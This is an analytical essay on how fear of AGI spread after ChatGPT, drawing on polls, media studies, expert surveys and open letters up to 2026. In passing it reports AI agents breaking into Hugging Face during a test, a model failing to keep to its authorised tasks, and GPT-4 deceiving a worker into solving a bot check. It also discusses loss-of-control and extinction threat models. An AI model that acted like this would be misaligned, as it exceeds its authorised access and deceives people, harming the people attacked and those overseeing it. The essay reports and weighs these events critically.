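After reading about the dangers, people took a gloomier view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor 147,324) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). Changing the wording had almost no effect. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI would match human teachers, though the LLM articles alone gave weak evidence of an effect.

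The experiment is least informative about losing control of AI, the outcome closest to fear of AGI. Even articles about catastrophe didn't clearly change people's views on it. Those views may be firmly set, or the questions may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change. In the second case, the questions would also have missed an effect of wording, so the "no effect" in the last column would be weak evidence that wording doesn't matter.

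The danger articles also had no comparison group. Participants answered different questions about safety testing before and after reading, so some of the apparent loss of confidence may come from the change of questions. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because that question stayed the same. These problems have little effect on the comparison of wordings, since both groups of readers got the same questions in the same order.

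A smaller finding suggests that fear can lead to anthropomorphism. Participants also described a picture of a chat with a chatbot, and those who had read about the dangers used more human-like language afterwards. The researchers call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor they report is 2.671, which would normally count as weak. The articles were also full of human-like language, so readers may have copied the style.

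In the experiment, reading phrases such as "the AI thinks" for an hour or less seemed to make very little difference, which weakens the common complaint that such phrases in journalism frighten or mislead readers. Earlier work by Nanna Inie and colleagues likewise found that human-like descriptions didn't affect trust overall. But nearly nine in ten of Hou's participants had already used a chatbot, and all of them had presumably read about AI for years, so they may have seen too many human-like verbs already for a few more to matter.

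Reading about a chatbot, as Hou's participants did, is also very different from talking to one. Hou's results therefore apply to the language of articles, and the effect of a chatbot's own language remains open until someone tests it. An experiment could give people two versions of the same model, one warm and one impersonal, and ask them a month later about both AGI and the chatbot.

### Fourteen points in eight months

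Americans became more worried about AI soon after ChatGPT appeared. The Pew Research Center regularly asks them whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, to 52 per cent in August 2023.

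The timing suggests chatbots as a possible cause, but a lot happened in those eight months. Microsoft released Sydney, OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of people signed the letter calling for a pause, Hinton left Google, and Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Nearly everyone in the country was exposed to the same news, so there is no comparison group of otherwise similar people who missed it.

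Most people also hadn't talked to ChatGPT. Pew found in July 2023 that only 18 per cent of adults had ever used it. If these users had started out as worried as everyone else, 38 per cent of them were already more concerned than excited, and only the other 62 per cent could have changed their answer:

largest possible rise from users = 0.62 × 18 ≈ 11 percentage points

The actual rise was 14 points, so on these assumptions, using ChatGPT couldn't account for the whole increase even if it had alarmed every user who wasn't already alarmed. This limit isn't exact, because users may have been less worried to begin with and some people had tried other chatbots. Still, most of the people who became more concerned had probably read or heard about chatbots rather than used one.

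Later surveys support the same conclusion. By early 2025, according to Pew, 34 per cent of adults had used ChatGPT, nearly twice as many as in 2023. In June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, the same as three years earlier. If talking to chatbots steadily made people more afraid, that share should have risen. Some users may have grown more anxious while others got used to the technology, as people seem to have done with desktop computers, and the two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

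### What people are worried about

Pew asks about AI in daily life, and a person can be more concerned than excited because she is worried about her job, her children's homework or fake videos. To measure fear of AGI, pollsters have to ask about something closer to AGI.

Survey questions about extinction come closer to measuring fear of AGI, though they don't mention it either. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found that 46 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. A few weeks later, AIMS asked its own sample the same question and found that 51.5 per cent were. In the AIMS supplement, 47.9 per cent of those with an opinion also agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 57.2 per cent agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so some people seem to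 have agreed with both statements.

People can hold both views without contradiction if they think we could control AI but won't. It is at least as likely that many respondents have no settled opinion and tend to agree with whatever they read. In the same survey, 71 per cent supported government regulation to slow AI down, and 36.7 per cent agreed with a statement opposing it. Choosing "somewhat agree" also doesn't mean that someone is very worried. The answers show that most Americans no longer see extinction as a fringe idea, but not that half of them seriously expect it to happen.

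Much of the support for banning AGI may reflect a general dislike of machines that come too close to being people, rather than fear of AGI in particular. In the supplement, 62.9 per cent of those with an opinion wanted to ban the development of AGI that is smarter than humans, but 69.5 per cent wanted to ban sentient AI, and 72.3 per cent wanted to ban robot-human hybrids, which hardly anyone has proposed to build.

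## Does fear of AGI serve AI companies and crowd out present harms?

Some critics say the AI industry profits from the public's fear of extinction by using warnings about AGI to advertise its products. They also say talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Either claim could be true without the other. A warning could help a company raise money without reducing attention to present harms, and a sincere warning from a retired professor could still displace news coverage of a wrongful arrest.

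### Criticism that repeats the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, popularised the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. He meant criticism that accepts a company's claims about the power of its product but responds with alarm instead of excitement. He criticised, for example, the belief that social media companies can steer people's behaviour almost at will, which is what those companies would like advertisers to think.

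NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which Vinsel complained that academics who publicly deplore the harms of technology often go on to study whatever technology is newest and most hyped. If hardly anyone is using it yet, it can't be what is hurting people now.

The release of GPT-2 shows how a warning can work as publicity. In February 2019 OpenAI said it would hold back the full version because people might use it to produce false news and spam, and newspapers reported that the company had built an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The company may well have been sincere, but it was also telling the world that its model was unusually powerful.

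In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue more broadly that people who expect AI to destroy humanity and people who expect it to solve every problem hold two versions of the same view, because both assume that enormously powerful machines are on the way. Bender and Hanna would rather ask what a particular system automates, who profits from it and who gets hurt.

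Repeating a company's claim is a mistake only if the claim is false. An environmentalist campaigning against a new oil field may accept the oil company's estimate of how much oil is there, and may even help its share price by doing so, but that doesn't affect whether the estimate is right. The same is true of claims about AI. The accusation of criti-hype was fairly strong against people who feared GPT-2, but it is weaker against people who worry about agents that have broken into other companies' computers.

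### Four ingredients of the ChatGPT hype

In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) tried to reconstruct how chatbots acquired their reputation between November 2022 and August 2024. He read the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures and 86 *New York Times* articles, and identified four elements of the hype around chatbots.

| Element | What it involves | Example |
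|---|---|---|
| Strategic ignorance | Presenting a text predictor as a source of knowledge | ChatGPT's start page said "Ask me anything", though the early version couldn't look anything up |
| The weird and eerie | Panic and fascination at a chatbot's uncanny side | Kevin Roose's published conversation with Sydney |
| The battle | Portraying technology companies as gladiators | A *New York Times* article on the "A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever" |
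| Crossing the line of the normal | Promising salvation or apocalypse | The 2023 statement on extinction, which the European Commission's president quoted in a speech |

The examples don't all come from companies, which makes it harder to describe the fear as their marketing. Roose is a journalist, and Bareis found that the newspaper used the battle metaphor more than the executives did. Google's Sundar Pichai told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. The clearest example of advertising in the table, "Ask me anything", isn't frightening.

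Bareis selected 86 articles about chatbots' abilities from several hundred search results and interpreted them without counting anything, so his study can't show how common any of the four elements was, even in the *New York Times*. He found his 17 people by following a network of people who refer to one another, so his list includes both Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Hinton and Bengio, whose interests are quite different.

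A bigger problem is that his definition of hype requires the promised future to be "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible". Calling a warning hype therefore already assumes that the danger is exaggerated and that the person giving the warning has something to gain. The study illustrates both assumptions but doesn't test them.

Another newspaper study, the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, found that AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023 was more critical than people had assumed.

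### Who gains from a warning?

The heads of AI companies do issue warnings about extinction. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Altman and Demis Hassabis signed the May 2023 statement, along with Hinton and more than 350 other people. Businesses don't usually warn that their own products could kill everyone on Earth. Critics argue that AI companies do so because the warnings may convince investors that the product is extremely powerful, and legislators that only a few large, responsible companies should be allowed to build it.

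Many signatories had no obvious stake in an AI company. A reader's comment on *Statement on AI Extinction* mentions the philosopher David Chalmers, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and Audrey Tang, who was then Taiwan's digital minister. Hinton had just quit his job at Google. The fear is also much older than the companies, as I. J. Good's 1965 article shows. Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

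But the movement as a whole does have financial interests. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* names Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried as the biggest funders of the movements behind the panic, and all three invested in Anthropic. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute behind the pause letter. Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company the same year. He had an obvious reason to want his rivals to stop for six months, though he had also been warning about AI for nearly a decade.

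If fear of AGI were good for business, AI companies should welcome laws that take it seriously. Bareis describes SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made developers test their models and accept liability for catastrophes. The organisation behind the extinction statement helped to draft the bill, large technology companies lobbied against it, and the governor vetoed it. A cynic could reply that companies want the fear without the rules, and that may be true. But if supporting regulation shows that a company wants to shut out rivals, and opposing it shows that the company wants to avoid rules, then nothing a company does could count as evidence against the claim that it benefits from fear.

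Fear also looks like a poor way to attract customers. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, people who read about AI's dangers became more pessimistic about its effect on society. ChatGPT had gained 100 million users by February 2023, before either open letter appeared. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) therefore suggests a simpler explanation for why investment and alarm rose together: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made people worry. It also points to agreements that restricted what people could say about OpenAI. These covered harms of every kind, which is hard to explain if the company wanted to encourage talk of extinction.

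### What the pauses of 2026 show

Bareis writes that no company paused its AI development after the letters of 2023, but some did in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. Mark Zuckerberg said the same month that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

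A delay is better evidence of sincerity than a statement, because it costs money and gives competitors time to catch up. A company that talked about danger only to impress investors would have little reason to delay. But fear of lawsuits, angry customers or new regulation would also be a good reason, so we can infer from a delay that a company thinks its product has problems, but not that it takes the risk of extinction seriously.

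The pauses therefore suggest that the companies believed particular systems were misbehaving, but are weaker evidence about whether anyone there fears AGI. They were partial and fairly short, and by November ARC Prize was already listing a score for GPT-6.2. A delay can be good publicity, as GPT-2 showed in 2019, but the misuse was hypothetical then, whereas in 2026 another company had actually been attacked.

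### The reply to the pause letter

Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper were annoyed to find that the pause letter cited their work. Three days after the letter came out, DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google, published their reply. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but accused it of directing attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignoring three things that were already happening:

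- companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data on a huge scale to build their products;
- synthetic media were spreading rapidly, reproducing oppression and damaging people's sources of information;
- power was collecting in a few hands, which made social inequality worse.

They objected to human-like language partly because it shifts blame from a system's builders to the system. They wanted companies to document their training data and model designs, make clear when media is synthetic, and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems and artists whose work companies had used.

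The reply overstates when it says that the letter addressed none of the current harms, since the letter also included questions about propaganda and lost jobs. But the complaint about the letter's priorities has support, because the proposed six-month pause in training larger models would have done nothing for someone filtering the output of an existing one. Margaret Mitchell, one of the reply's four authors, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

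The editors of *Nature* joined the critics in June 2023, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people equals eight million expected deaths. This is a good reason not to dismiss extinction merely because it is speculative, but it is a poor guide to dividing a budget, because nobody knows how to estimate the probability reliably, and a large enough imagined disaster would justify neglecting everything else.

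According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, such as cyber attacks and child abuse material. The committee also said that catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out.

### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay in 2025 called "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed societies enormously, but over decades and under human control.

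Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that inventions take time to affect society. Researchers develop a method, then companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations change how they work to use them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. A hospital likewise has to test a model, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes before it can rely on the model for diagnoses. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect societies to have time to adapt, even if the models improve quickly.

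Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that fear of superintelligence could lead governments to let only a few licensed companies build powerful models. This would concentrate power in those companies, and a single failure could affect everyone who depended on them. This objection is more precise than the complaint about distraction because it explains how a remedy for a future danger could worsen a present one. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would help whichever view of AI turned out to be right, such as better computer security and accident reporting.

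The argument about slow adoption works well for jobs, but less well for the break-ins of 2026, because a developer can cause damage before customers adopt its systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Still, ordinary security improvements would have helped, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

### Headlines about extinction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about current harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

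Participants saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about either existential threats from AI, its immediate dangers or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across subjects. All participants then judged whether AI could cause outcomes such as biased decisions, false information and catastrophe, how much those outcomes would matter if they happened, and, in the second and third experiments, how likely they were within ten years.

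The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed the average rating.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 (unclear) |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
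| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |

"Unclear" means that the result could easily be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. Only the fall of 0.42 points towards distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold. It also didn't recur in the larger third experiment. Working back from the p-value of 0.45 that the researchers report there, the standard error is about 0.11 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.145, which gives this range for the true effect:

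0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.145 ≈ −0.17 to +0.39

If those headlines did make people think immediate harms would matter less, the effect was probably less than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale. In every group, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one risk simply makes readers worry less about another. But participants answered right after seeing five headlines, and two years of alarming news might have a different effect. They also came from Prolific, whose users differ from other Americans in many of their views about AI. Oddly, participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, though it is hard to see how biased software could matter as much as the end of humanity. Either the question didn't capture how large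 people thought the harms would be, or many of them didn't take the catastrophes literally.

### Attention with a limit

The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far when it concludes from these experiments that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Freire and colleagues point out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They also cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

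Survey respondents can rate every risk nine out of ten, but newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI, eight about discrimination and two about extinction. If it changes the split to five and five, discrimination loses three hearings, even if public concern about it hasn't fallen. But if alarm about extinction persuades the committee to hold twenty hearings, split evenly, discrimination gains two. We therefore need to know whether the total number of hearings grew, as well as how each topic's share changed.

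For some funders, the total did grow. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, just after the most intense period of extinction headlines, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. DAIR also received more per year from the foundation in 2023 than in 2021. These are only two organisations, and they might have received even more if nobody had been talking about extinction, but their grants don't fit a simple story in which the money moved elsewhere.

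Campaigners who fear extinction may have reason to talk about current harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns based on extinction have not kept people engaged, but that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If other campaigners act on these findings, fear of AGI could bring current harms more publicity.

### What the news covered

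*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The researchers collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular English-language news sites without paywalls. They used software to label the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as someone giving a warning or something being at risk.

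The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. The number of articles in the collection rose much more, from about 132 a month to 842:

before: 0.377 × 132 ≈ 50 articles a month mentioning danger

after: 0.448 × 842 ≈ 377 articles a month mentioning danger

Two people also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period and judged what the danger was. The table gives the share of sentences that presented AI as a source of danger. The last row gives the difference between the first two rows.

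| Danger from AI | First reader, before and after | Second reader, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 35% → 64% | 31% → 67.5% |
| Broad or unspecified | 13% → 28% | 16% → 30.5% |
| More specific, such as fraud | 22% → 36% | 15% → 37% |

Vague threats roughly doubled their share, which supports the critics' impression that coverage became more alarmist. But specific dangers gained as well, and there were several times as many articles. On these sites, at least, the growth of vague alarm didn't reduce coverage of concrete harms. ("Vague" is also not the same as "existential". A sentence that mentions "the risks of AI" and stops there would count.)

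In the same study, sentences that presented AI as thinking or speaking fell from 3.22 to 2.33 per cent of all sentences about AI as danger became more prominent. The software missed other language that treats AI as human, such as calling a chatbot "she". Even so, the result is some evidence against the idea that the press became more alarmed because it had begun to describe AI as a person.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) compared existential risk directly with other subjects. They used GPT-4o to find and sort the negative effects of AI described in 16,312 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could belong to several categories.

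| Category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and lost privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Articles about societal risks were seven times as common as articles about existential risks. The researchers compared GPT-4o's sorting of 1,060 examples with their own and found that it had put about 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but errors of that size are unlikely to account for a sevenfold difference.

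These figures combine nearly three years of news, so they can't show whether coverage of existential risk grew in 2023 at the expense of other topics. The environment is the topic most plausibly neglected, with about a quarter as much coverage as existential risk. Outlets' political leanings may explain part of that gap. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about existential risk than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent of articles compared with 6.8) and less about the environment (0.7 per cent compared with 2.4).

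The same researchers published a second analysis with different categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) placed 20 per cent of American articles under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category includes chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break as well as human extinction, so the figure does not measure coverage of extinction alone.

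Human-computer interaction was the least covered category in that analysis, at 9.3 per cent of articles across the six countries. It includes relying too heavily on AI and using it unsafely, which are among the main risks of a chatbot that talks like a friend. The articles stop in October 2024, before Adam Raine's death and his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI.

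## What the fears changed in expert opinion, campaigns and law

After ChatGPT's release, researchers, campaigners and legislators saw the same flood of news about AI as everyone else. Researchers brought their forecasts forward, campaigners wrote open letters, and governments held hearings and summits. The chatbots' human-like conversation may have contributed to these changes, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of better test results, a huge number of new users and a race between companies, which all came in the same months. Some of the changes had also begun before the release.

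### Thirteen years in one survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible. It defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, since "every task" includes surgery and wiring a house.

AI Impacts ran its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* from June to August 2022, ending about four months before ChatGPT came out. The next survey took place in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the two with a survey from 2016.

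| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in little more than one.

To get a single date from many answers, Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers, which gives that person's probability for every year. They then average the curves:

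F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

The published date is the year *t* in which the average probability, F(t), reaches 0.5. If three researchers give probabilities of 0.85, 0.45 and 0.20 for 2047, the average is 0.50 and their joint date is 2047, even though two of the three think such machines probably won't exist by then. The survey result therefore doesn't mean that most researchers expect such machines by 2047.

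### How much the wording matters

Half of the respondents named the year by which they put the chance at 10, 50 or 90 per cent. The other half estimated the chance at fixed points, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023, the first group's 50 per cent date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. Respondents who were asked when every occupation would be fully automatable gave a date of 2116, compared with 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. The two dates are hard to reconcile, because machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap of about 70 years, but the occupation question came after several questions about particular jobs, which may have made people think harder about the obstacles.

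So 2047 is a poor guide to when anything will happen. The change since 2022 is more reliable, because both surveys used the same questions. Even the more cautious wording gave 34 years, compared with 37 years overall in 2022. The date for occupations also moved earlier, by 48 years. The 2023 survey invited people from six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues held similar opinions.

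Only about 17 per cent of the people invited in 2022 answered, and about 15 per cent in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes a badly skewed sample less likely. But they can't rule out that people with strong feelings about advanced AI were keener to answer.

### What changed researchers' minds?

The timing suggests the new chatbots were the cause, and hardly anything else in AI that year was as prominent. But the surveys had no question about why people chose their dates. A researcher might have been impressed by talking to ChatGPT, GPT-4's exam results or the amount of money entering the field.

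Both surveys also asked about 32 particular tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a good history essay. The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do them moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Researchers may have formed a new general impression of AI without changing their minds much about what it would be able to do. However, most of these tasks already seemed only about a decade away, so their dates had less room to move.

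Expecting such machines sooner doesn't seem to have made researchers more afraid of them. In both surveys, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent. Respondents also continued to give the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development, about an even chance of being broadly correct. In 2023, 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one.

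Older surveys are a reason not to make too much of the 13 years. In 2012 and 2013, long before ChatGPT, experts polled for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) already gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. The survey's definition was easier to meet, and its respondents included attendees of AGI conferences, so the comparison is rough. Forecasts can also move later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when researchers who had taken part in the 2016 survey answered again in 2019, their date went from 2062 to 2076.

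### Doubts about scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report on the future of the field. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent of respondents to the report's survey thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, 67 per cent of whom worked in universities and 19 per cent in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

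This doesn't necessarily contradict AI Impacts' results, because AAAI asked about a method and AI Impacts asked about a date. A researcher can believe that bigger versions of today's systems won't be enough and still expect someone to find the missing idea within twenty years. The panel's answers are evidence against the view that AI researchers as a group saw ChatGPT as AGI in the making. They are weaker evidence that AGI is far off, especially since the later gains on the ARC puzzles didn't come from scaling alone.

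Experts can doubt scaling and still take the danger seriously. Stuart Russell, who contributed to the AAAI report, says in TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute* that the vast investments in scaling "always seemed to me to be misplaced". He has also signed three of the best-known public warnings about advanced AI.

### The pause letter

The first of these was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed it too, and the list eventually reached 31,810 names. Some early signatures were fake because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to check them.

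The signatories wanted every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if companies wouldn't. During the pause, companies and independent experts would agree on safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. The letter also listed other requests to governments, including new regulators, tracking of very large computing facilities, watermarks and liability for harm.

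Murray (2023), writing for the University of California, introduces the letter by recalling ChatGPT's human-like answers and Sydney's declaration of love, but the letter mentions neither. Its stated reason is that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". It also warns of "powerful digital minds" and of "nonhuman minds" that might "outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The threat it describes is that these minds would be cleverer than people, and it does not suggest that they would have feelings.

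Human-like talk may still have affected the letter indirectly. The letter supports its claim about general tasks by citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which Bubeck's team based largely on questioning GPT-4 in conversation. A week later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gave two examples of harm done through talk. GPT-4 had tricked a worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out, and a person had died by suicide after a "conversation" with a chatbot. The institute used these as evidence that AI can cause harm whether or not AGI is hype, so they support worries about deception and attachment more than worries about general intelligence.

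### One sentence about extinction

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, but no leader from Meta signed. Bengio and Hinton also signed. Hinton's fear came largely from the way digital networks share what they learn.

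The sentence gives no reason and proposes no policy, which made it easy to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the aim was to open up discussion and show how many people took the most severe risks seriously. The press release gives the reason that "future AIs" could threaten human existence, but it doesn't mention chatbots.

Peter Norvig also signed the statement. Five months later he and Agüera y Arcas wrote that AGI had already arrived, and they did not treat this as a catastrophe. Norvig evidently thought that the systems of 2023 were general and that the risk of extinction came from something else or would come later. A signature on the statement is therefore poor evidence that someone feared AGI as such.

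### A ban with conditions

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a much more radical demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Russell also signed this statement. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among the other signatories. By 2026 the statement had more than 134,000 signatures.

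The signatories call for a prohibition because many companies aim to create, within a decade, systems that outperform everyone at nearly all cognitive tasks. They list dangers ranging from lost jobs to extinction. Only one signatory's comment mentions human-like chatbots. In Hardin's (2026) press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asks whether AI also needs to "imitate humans, groom our kids" and make money from advertising. He believes this is what technology companies mean by superintelligence. His complaint is about existing products, so it would be just as strong if superintelligence were impossible.

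The statement's two conditions are vague, because it doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or who would measure public support. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a prohibition that could last for decades seems to be one or the other. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95 per cent of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. The institute's poll had found that 5 per cent supported the existing, unregulated development of AI, which doesn't show that the other 95 per cent opposed a race. A better figure from the same poll is the 64 per cent who thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

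### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. The blogger thezvi reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 names a day later. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They said this was needed because leading companies think they are close to automating AI research, so AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it. I. J. Good described this danger in 1965. A machine that could do the research could bring it about without ever holding a conversation.

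A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) links the letter's momentum to that disclosure and quotes Altman as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". But the letter doesn't mention the break-in, and Anthropic said its support was in line with research on self-improving AI it had published in June. The break-in probably persuaded some people to sign but can't be the only reason for the letter.

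Employees know more about unreleased systems than celebrities do, so their warning deserves more weight. But most of their colleagues didn't sign. One count on the evening of the launch, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the share of employees who had signed at 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Many of the rest work in sales or administration and may never have considered signing. According to the copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), nearly a quarter of the 1,134 signatories that day were anonymous.

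Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter was too mild. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either models that hack companies or future machines that replace humanity, and that readers would probably think of the first while many signatories meant the second. This ambiguity helped attract signatures, but it also means we can't tell how many signatories fear extinction.

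The table compares the reasons given in the four texts themselves.

| Statement | Request | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training beyond GPT-4 for six months | General ability of existing systems |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk a global priority | None in the sentence; future AI in the press release |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit development until two conditions hold | General ability of planned systems |
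| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Prepare tools for slowing down | AI that automates AI research |

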